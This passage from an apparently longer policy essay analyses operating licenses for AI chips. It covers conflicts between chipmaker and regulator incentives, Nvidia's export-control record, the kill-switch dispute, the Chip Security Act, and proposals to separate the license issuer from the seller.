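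Expiry would mean different things to the seller and the regulator, which would cause practical trouble. A vendor that stops a customer's chips over a late invoice may lose the customer, so it will usually allow a grace period. Thirty days is short compared with a one-year license. But Petrie's sample operating license lasts a little under six days, so the same grace period would let an owner keep running the chips for about five times the length of the license after the regulator had refused to renew it.

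### When a seller would refuse a renewal

The conflict is sharpest if the chipmaker issues operating licenses itself and charges for them. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips and pays $2,000 a year to renew each one, or $20 million in total. (These figures are invented, like the others in this example.) The law forbids renewals for certain users, and the chipmaker learns that this site is working for one of them. Issuing the license files costs almost nothing, so nearly all of the $20 million is profit. A chipmaker that cares only about money will refuse if

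chance of detection × penalty > lost margin.

| Chance that the authorities detect the renewal and punish it | Penalty needed to make refusal pay |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | More than $40 million |
| 20 percent | More than $100 million |
| 10 percent | More than $200 million |
| 5 percent | More than $400 million |
| 1 percent | More than $2 billion |

If the law capped the fine at twice the value of the sale, the chipmaker could lose at most $40 million, and it would refuse the sale only if it thought detection more likely than not. A cap of ten times the value would deter the sale if the chance of detection were above 10 percent.

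Refusing the renewal could cost the chipmaker more than the $20 million. If the site was also about to order 10,000 new chips, each earning the chipmaker $8,500, the chipmaker might lose another $85 million. With a 10 percent chance of detection, the penalty would then have to exceed $1.05 billion.

Sellers also rarely know that a customer is a front. If the chipmaker thinks there is one chance in five that this site is working for a prohibited user, and would be penalized only if it is, the expected penalty is a fifth as large. At a 10 percent chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed $1 billion to outweigh even the renewal alone. A law that punishes only sellers who knew makes this worse, because the chipmaker might lose the customer by asking questions and has nothing to gain from asking.

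Raising the penalty far enough would make the chipmaker refuse too many sites. With a $4 billion penalty and a 10 percent chance of detection, it would refuse any site it thought had more than a 5 percent chance of being a front. Nineteen out of twenty sites near that threshold would be harmless, and the chipmaker would ignore the harm that refusals did to their owners. Only a regulator has a reason to weigh a site's possible harm against its benefits.

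One objection is that no sensible company would run such a risk for $20 million. That is less than 0.02 percent of the $115.8 billion Nvidia took in during the October quarter, and the company could lose its export licenses and its executives could be prosecuted. This is a good argument if the people deciding on renewals consider the whole risk to the company, but a salesperson with a quota may not.

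Recent evidence on Nvidia's own controls is not reassuring, though much of it comes from politicians' accounts of closed-door interviews. Four members of Congress questioned Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, under oath on December 2, 2026. Cyprus Mail's *US lawmakers question Nvidia’s export control oversight after lawyer interview* (2026) reports that the Democrat Gregory Meeks said Nvidia "had no real person in charge" of export compliance. The Republican Brian Mast said the company probably had the controls of a maker of video game chips. The New Republic's *Nvidia’s Top Lawyer Confirms Trump Put Our National Security for Sale* reports that Meeks also said Teter was not aware of any checks by Nvidia on the H200s it had shipped to China. Without such checks, the chance of detecting violations stays low. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators the next day that a team at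 the company works to keep its technology from bad actors.

Nvidia has also tried to loosen the rules on whom it must check. In January 2026, US officials working out conditions for H200 sales to China wanted sellers to identify their cloud customers before shipping any chips, and to check every buyer ordering more than a few thousand. According to Semafor's reporting, relayed in Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026), Teter called the cloud requirement a deal-killer, and Nvidia pushed to raise the threshold to tens of thousands of chips. The invented site with 10,000 chips would have needed vetting under the officials' threshold but not under Nvidia's. The 2,048 chips that DeepSeek used to train V3 would probably have fallen below both thresholds.

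Nvidia also asked Alibaba and ByteDance for their views on the proposed license conditions, and Teter presented their edits on a call with US agencies, according to a congressional summary described in Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, had asked Teter to join the call. The department said that agencies have long discussed proposed conditions with applicants, but it's unclear whether the department accepted any of the edits. Regulators can reasonably ask an applicant what is workable, but a company that also issued the licenses would decide for itself whether those same customers met the conditions.

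A seller will sometimes refuse a very large customer. Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, and in 2024 US authorities began investigating whether it had smuggled some of them to China. Nvidia says it stopped all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025. But Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 Nvidia processors that November, according to Bloomberg reporting that Freedom Bunker summarizes. The records don't identify the seller. Megaspeed says it complies with export control laws.

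### The dispute over kill switches

A seller that refused exactly the right customers would still have to persuade the others to buy chips that someone in the United States could refuse to license. Chinese officials voiced this fear in the summer of 2025, before any such chip existed.

On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over its H20 chip (Tang 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*). According to the translation in heise's *"Sophisticated" backdoors*, the regulator said that US lawmakers wanted tracking in exported chips and that American AI experts had described Nvidia's technology for tracking and "remote shutdown" as mature. It asked Nvidia to explain the risk and supply documents.

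Beijing may have had other motives. Over the same few weeks, Chinese authorities sent companies notices discouraging them from using the H20, especially for government work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). A government that wants its companies to buy domestic chips benefits from suspicion of foreign ones, whether or not it shares that suspicion.

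Nvidia answered in August 2025 with a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The company denied that its chips had kill switches and argued that they never should, because a built-in way to disable a chip would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors." It cited the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency promoted in 1993. The government kept a way around the encryption, researchers found flaws in the design, and users lost confidence in it. Nvidia also compared a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

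Some of these arguments don't apply to offline licensing. Nvidia objected to controls that could disable a chip remotely "without user knowledge and consent." With offline licensing, the regulator can't reach the chip, and the owner knows how much use is left. Unlike Clipper's key, the license wouldn't give anyone access to the owner's data. Someone who stole the regulator's signing key could issue licenses but couldn't stop a chip. To stop chips, an attacker would have to keep the issuing service down until the owners' budgets ran out, which could take days or months depending on their size.

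The parking brake comparison is harder to answer. The owner of a licensed chip depends on someone else's continued approval, and a published expiry date doesn't change that. Nvidia's supporters add that customers abroad would turn to Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips. DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* similarly argues that tracking would raise doubts about the reliability of American AI technology. The number of customers lost would depend on how good the alternatives are. In 2025, Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* judged that Huawei and other Chinese makers were still far behind in quality and scale.

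Whether a buyer switches to a rival would also depend on how much it would lose if its chips suddenly stopped working. Suppose a cloud company abroad would be $2,000 worse off per chip if it bought from a rival. It thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the regulator will refuse to renew the license halfway through the chip's four-year life, which would cost it the remaining $5,000 of value. The expected loss is $500, so it still buys the American chip. A foreign government might lose $50,000 per chip if its tax system stopped overnight. At the same 10 percent chance, its expected loss would be $5,000, so it would buy from the rival. Distrust would therefore drive away governments and operators of essential services long before it drove away ordinary cloud companies.

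Defenders of operating licenses can reply that a vendor's own commercial lock raises the same fear. If a foreign company rents part of a chip's capacity by subscription from an American vendor, the vendor can refuse to renew, and the US government can order it to. The vendor would almost certainly obey, because the penalty for defying the order would far exceed the subscription fees. Nvidia's exception for "optional software features, controlled by the user" doesn't cover a subscription that the vendor controls.

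This reply is limited by the differences between commercial locks and operating licenses. A buyer who dislikes a commercial lock can pay for the full chip or buy a perpetual license, and loses only the locked part if a subscription ends. An operating license is compulsory and covers the whole chip. Nvidia is also not being inconsistent, since it sells almost no locks of this kind. The comparison is a stronger argument against the hope that commercial licenses would make operating licenses familiar. If Nvidia began selling locked accelerators abroad, foreign governments would have a reason to worry about shutdowns before any regulator had required a license.

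### The Chip Security Act and a stricter bill to follow

The Chip Security Act, the bill at the center of this argument, was introduced in Congress in May 2025 and is meant to detect smuggling. It would not shut down any chips. Eastland reports that it would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. According to The Standard, chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users.

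The bill would let Commerce choose how to do this. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would allow mechanisms in software, firmware or hardware, or physical ones such as periodic audits at the customer's site, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post whose author claims no legal expertise. Any of these would raise the chance of detection in the refusal rule. If it rose from 10 to 50 percent, the penalty needed to make the chipmaker refuse the 10,000-chip site would fall from $200 million to $40 million.

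Industry groups opposed the bill anyway. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), whose members include Nvidia, joined other trade groups in calling the tracking requirements "burdensome." On March 3, 2026, its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* objected to mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms." John Neuffer, the SIA's chief executive, said that rushing to require them by law could undermine trust in American chips.

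Accounts of Nvidia's position conflict. According to former staffers cited in a Semafor report that Freedom Bunker relays, Nvidia told congressional staff in 2025 that locating its chips would require entirely new technology and that owners could easily fool the tracking. But Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives responded in technical discussions with the equivalent of "yes, of course we can do it," though they never put it in writing, according to Infobae. Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

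Nvidia has called location checks in software "technically feasible to develop," according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a group campaigning for the bill. The statements may refer to different kinds of check, since one that places a chip in roughly the right country is much easier to build than one that a determined smuggler can't disable. For the simpler kind, Transformer cites estimates from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, that the firmware update might cost less than $1 million and that the system would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each. The servers would then cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. Cost seems unlikely to have been the main objection, at least for Nvidia.

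The bill's deadlines grew longer during 2026. Rehman compared the March text with the original and found that the deadline for the first requirement had grown from 180 days to one year. Commerce would also have two years instead of one to assess stronger mechanisms, then up to two more years to require them if it chose to. Rehman assumes that industry pressure, mainly from the SIA, explains the longer deadlines.

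By December 2026 Nvidia had changed course and said it would require non-US neoclouds to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. Congress was then preparing to question Huang about export controls, after reports of his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. On December 3 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defense bill, which congressional leaders had already approved. According to Eastland, he was the last lawmaker who had to agree. Congress still has to pass the defense bill, as it has every year for half a century, but the Chip Security Act has already survived the talks that reconcile the House and Senate versions, when the White House typically lobbies for final changes.

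In May 2025, Foster already wanted both to track chips and to keep them from starting up unless they were properly licensed under export controls, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). Foster, a former particle physicist who had designed chips himself, acknowledged that blocking startup would be harder to build than tracking, but thought it was time to begin discussing it with manufacturers.

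Foster now plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027, and his party will control the House from January. According to Infobae, the bill would require licenses to operate advanced processors, and each processor would have to check its license before connecting. That would be an operating license in the sense used here. But the reported plan leaves out the most important details, such as who would issue the licenses, how long they would last and whether the chip would meter its use. If a chip checked its license only at startup, its owner could keep running it after the regulator refused a renewal, until the next restart.

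### Sellers who come to favor licensing

So far the seller has resisted regulation that the regulator wants, but the two could also agree too easily. In 1983 the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described how a company can profit by raising its rivals' costs, even when its own costs rise too. The company gains if the price it can charge rises by more than its average cost, and it doesn't have to sell at a loss or drive anyone out of business.

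Suppose the law requires a tamper-resistant license mechanism that costs each chipmaker $200 million to design (an invented figure). The leading maker sells two million accelerators during the design's life, so it spends $100 per chip on the mechanism. A newcomer that sells 50,000 has to recover $4,000 per chip, so it either raises its price or gives up. If the leader had been discounting 400,000 of its chips by $1,000 each to keep customers from switching to the newcomer, it can now end the discount and earn another $400 million, twice what the mechanism cost to design.

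The danger is much smaller for cheap mechanisms. Even the highest estimate for location checks, $12.5 million a year, would come to $250 a chip for a maker selling 50,000 chips a year, and makers could reduce that by sharing the servers.

Until late 2026 the industry did not act as though it expected to gain from regulation that burdened rivals. Nvidia declined to endorse the Chip Security Act, and its trade association fought it. One reason may be that an American law would raise costs for Nvidia, AMD and American newcomers but not for Huawei. An international agreement that also bound Chinese chipmakers would remove that objection and give large companies more reason to support licensing.

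Nvidia may have changed course to gain an advantage over competitors or to ease political pressure. If Congress requires tracking, Nvidia already has a working tool in Fleet Intelligence, while smaller rivals would have to build or buy one. The company promoted its "new piece of technology" after Huang's hearing and also signaled that it might support limits on exports to US adversaries, The Standard reported. But Nvidia faced hostile questions from three congressional committees in one week, which gave it an obvious reason to do all this whatever the effect on competitors.

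Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked for US regulators, gave the better-known account of such alliances, also in 1983, calling them coalitions of bootleggers and Baptists. Baptists had moral reasons to support laws against Sunday alcohol sales, and bootleggers benefited because the laws closed their legal competitors for the day. In chip licensing, the Baptists would be people worried about smuggling or dangerous AI, and the bootleggers would be companies that gain from the rules. Such an alliance can produce a good law, but the public-spirited side may care mainly about passing it, while the companies care a great deal about details such as who issues the licenses.

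Controlling the keys would be worth a lot to a chipmaker. In the invented accelerator market, a full chip is worth $2,500 a year to a high-value buyer. A vendor that sells unlocking by subscription can charge that buyer up to $1,500 a year, because the owner keeps the locked chip's basic capacity without subscribing. If the vendor also issued the operating license, it could threaten to stop the whole chip and demand up to $2,500. For a site of 10,000 chips, that would be up to $25 million a year on hardware the owner had already bought.

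Buyers who expected this would pay less for the chip up front, so the chipmaker would gain most from owners who hadn't expected it. Petrie's firmware version would affect many such owners, because the chipmaker could install it on chips already in use.

The chipmaker could also use the license to suppress the secondhand market. If each resold accelerator replaced the sale of a new one, the chipmaker would lose $8,500 each time. Refusing to license secondhand owners would push those customers to buy new chips. Resale is one route for smuggling, so a regulator has an interest in knowing who buys used accelerators, and it would be hard to tell whether the chipmaker had refused a license for security or to protect its sales.

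### Separating the issuer from the seller

The obvious remedy is to have someone other than the chipmaker issue operating licenses. Petrie suggests that another party approve customers while the chipmaker distributes the license files. A regulator could go further and sign the licenses with a key the chipmaker never has. The chipmaker would then lose its $2,000 per renewal and most of its power over secondhand buyers, but it would still want its customers approved so it could sell them more chips.

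The maker would still sign the firmware, which contains the license check. Under pressure from a large customer or its own government, the maker could sign a version that omitted the check or accepted licenses from someone else. To prevent this, the maker could burn the regulator's public key into the chip's fuses at the factory, and the chip could reject any change to the license check that the maker and the regulator hadn't both signed. The hardware would need this protection from the start, so it wouldn't help with chips already sold.

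A regulator that collects a fee for each license it grants has some reason, as the seller does, not to refuse one. It could avoid this by charging the same fee for every application, whatever the outcome. To help newcomers, the government could publish a design that any chipmaker may use. If that reduced the design cost from $200 million to $20 million, the newcomer's burden would fall from $4,000 a chip to $400.

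A separate regulator would have its own bias, toward delay. Its officials would face blame for approving a site that turned out to be dangerous, but few people would notice the harm from a hundred slow renewals. Deadlines and a right of appeal would help. If the regulator missed its deadline, the existing license could renew automatically once, which would protect honest owners from delays but give a dangerous site one more budget of use.

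Moving the key from the company to the government would probably increase foreign distrust. A foreign buyer who worries that Nvidia might obey Washington will worry more if Washington signs the licenses itself. The buyer's own government could share control. For example, a chip could accept a renewal signed by any two of three parties: the US regulator, the buyer's government and an international body. Washington could not then stop a foreign country's chips on its own, even if it had evidence that the owner was dangerous.
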